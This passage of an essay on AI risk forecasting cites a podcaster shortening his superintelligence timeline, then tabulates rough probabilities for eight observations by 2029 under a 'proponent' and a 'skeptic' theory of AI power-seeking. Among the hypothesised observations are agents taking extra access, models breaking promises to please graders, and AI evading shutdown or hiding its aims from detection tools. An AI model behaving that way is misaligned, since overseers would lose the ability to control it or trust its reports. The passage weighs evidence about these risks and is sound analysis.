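The same month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind about how soon superintelligence will arrive. Earlier in 2026, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so fast in mathematics.

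A mathematical result changed Patel's mind about a date, not about what AI will want, so a similar result would hardly have changed the views of either group in the 2023 study.

### Eight observations

The table below compares a proponent and a skeptic who agree on how capable AI will become. The proponent thinks that unintended power-seeking will grow with AI's abilities and that fixes will fall behind. The skeptic thinks ordinary engineering will keep up. The percentages are rough estimates of how likely each observation is by the end of 2029 under each theory, assuming companies keep building more capable agents and let outsiders test them. Anyone who disagrees with a figure should replace it before the result is known.

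If the observation in the first row does not occur, the odds on the proponent's theory should fall to a third of what they were. The rows are not independent, so people should not multiply their figures together. A proponent who expects AI to hide its aims might object to the figure for the sixth row, but would then have to explain why tools that find planted plots would miss real ones.

| Observation | Probability if the proponent is right | Probability if the skeptic is right | Who should move |
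|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained not to take extra access still take more of it as the payoff rises, in situations unlike their training | 75% | 25% | Skeptics: the odds on the proponent's theory triple |
| After developers train cheating away, models still break promises when they believe the grader rewards it | 70% | 35% | Skeptics: the odds double |
| A failure that developers said they had fixed comes back and does far more harm | 60% | 20% | Skeptics: the odds triple |
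| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | 75% | 50% | Skeptics, a little, but much more if they had doubted that AI would be able to |
| Safety methods developed on weaker agents work unchanged through three large increases in what agents could get away with | 15% | 60% | Proponents: the odds fall to a quarter |
| Agents run projects for months with real chances to gain power, and tools that reliably find planted plots find no others | 20% | 80% | Proponents: the odds fall to a quarter |
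| Newer models rarely misbehave openly, but nobody can check their aims | 65% | 75% | Proponents, very slightly |
| AI outdoes the best mathematicians in every branch of mathematics | 90% | 90% | Nobody about AI's aims, but people who expected this later should bring their dates forward |
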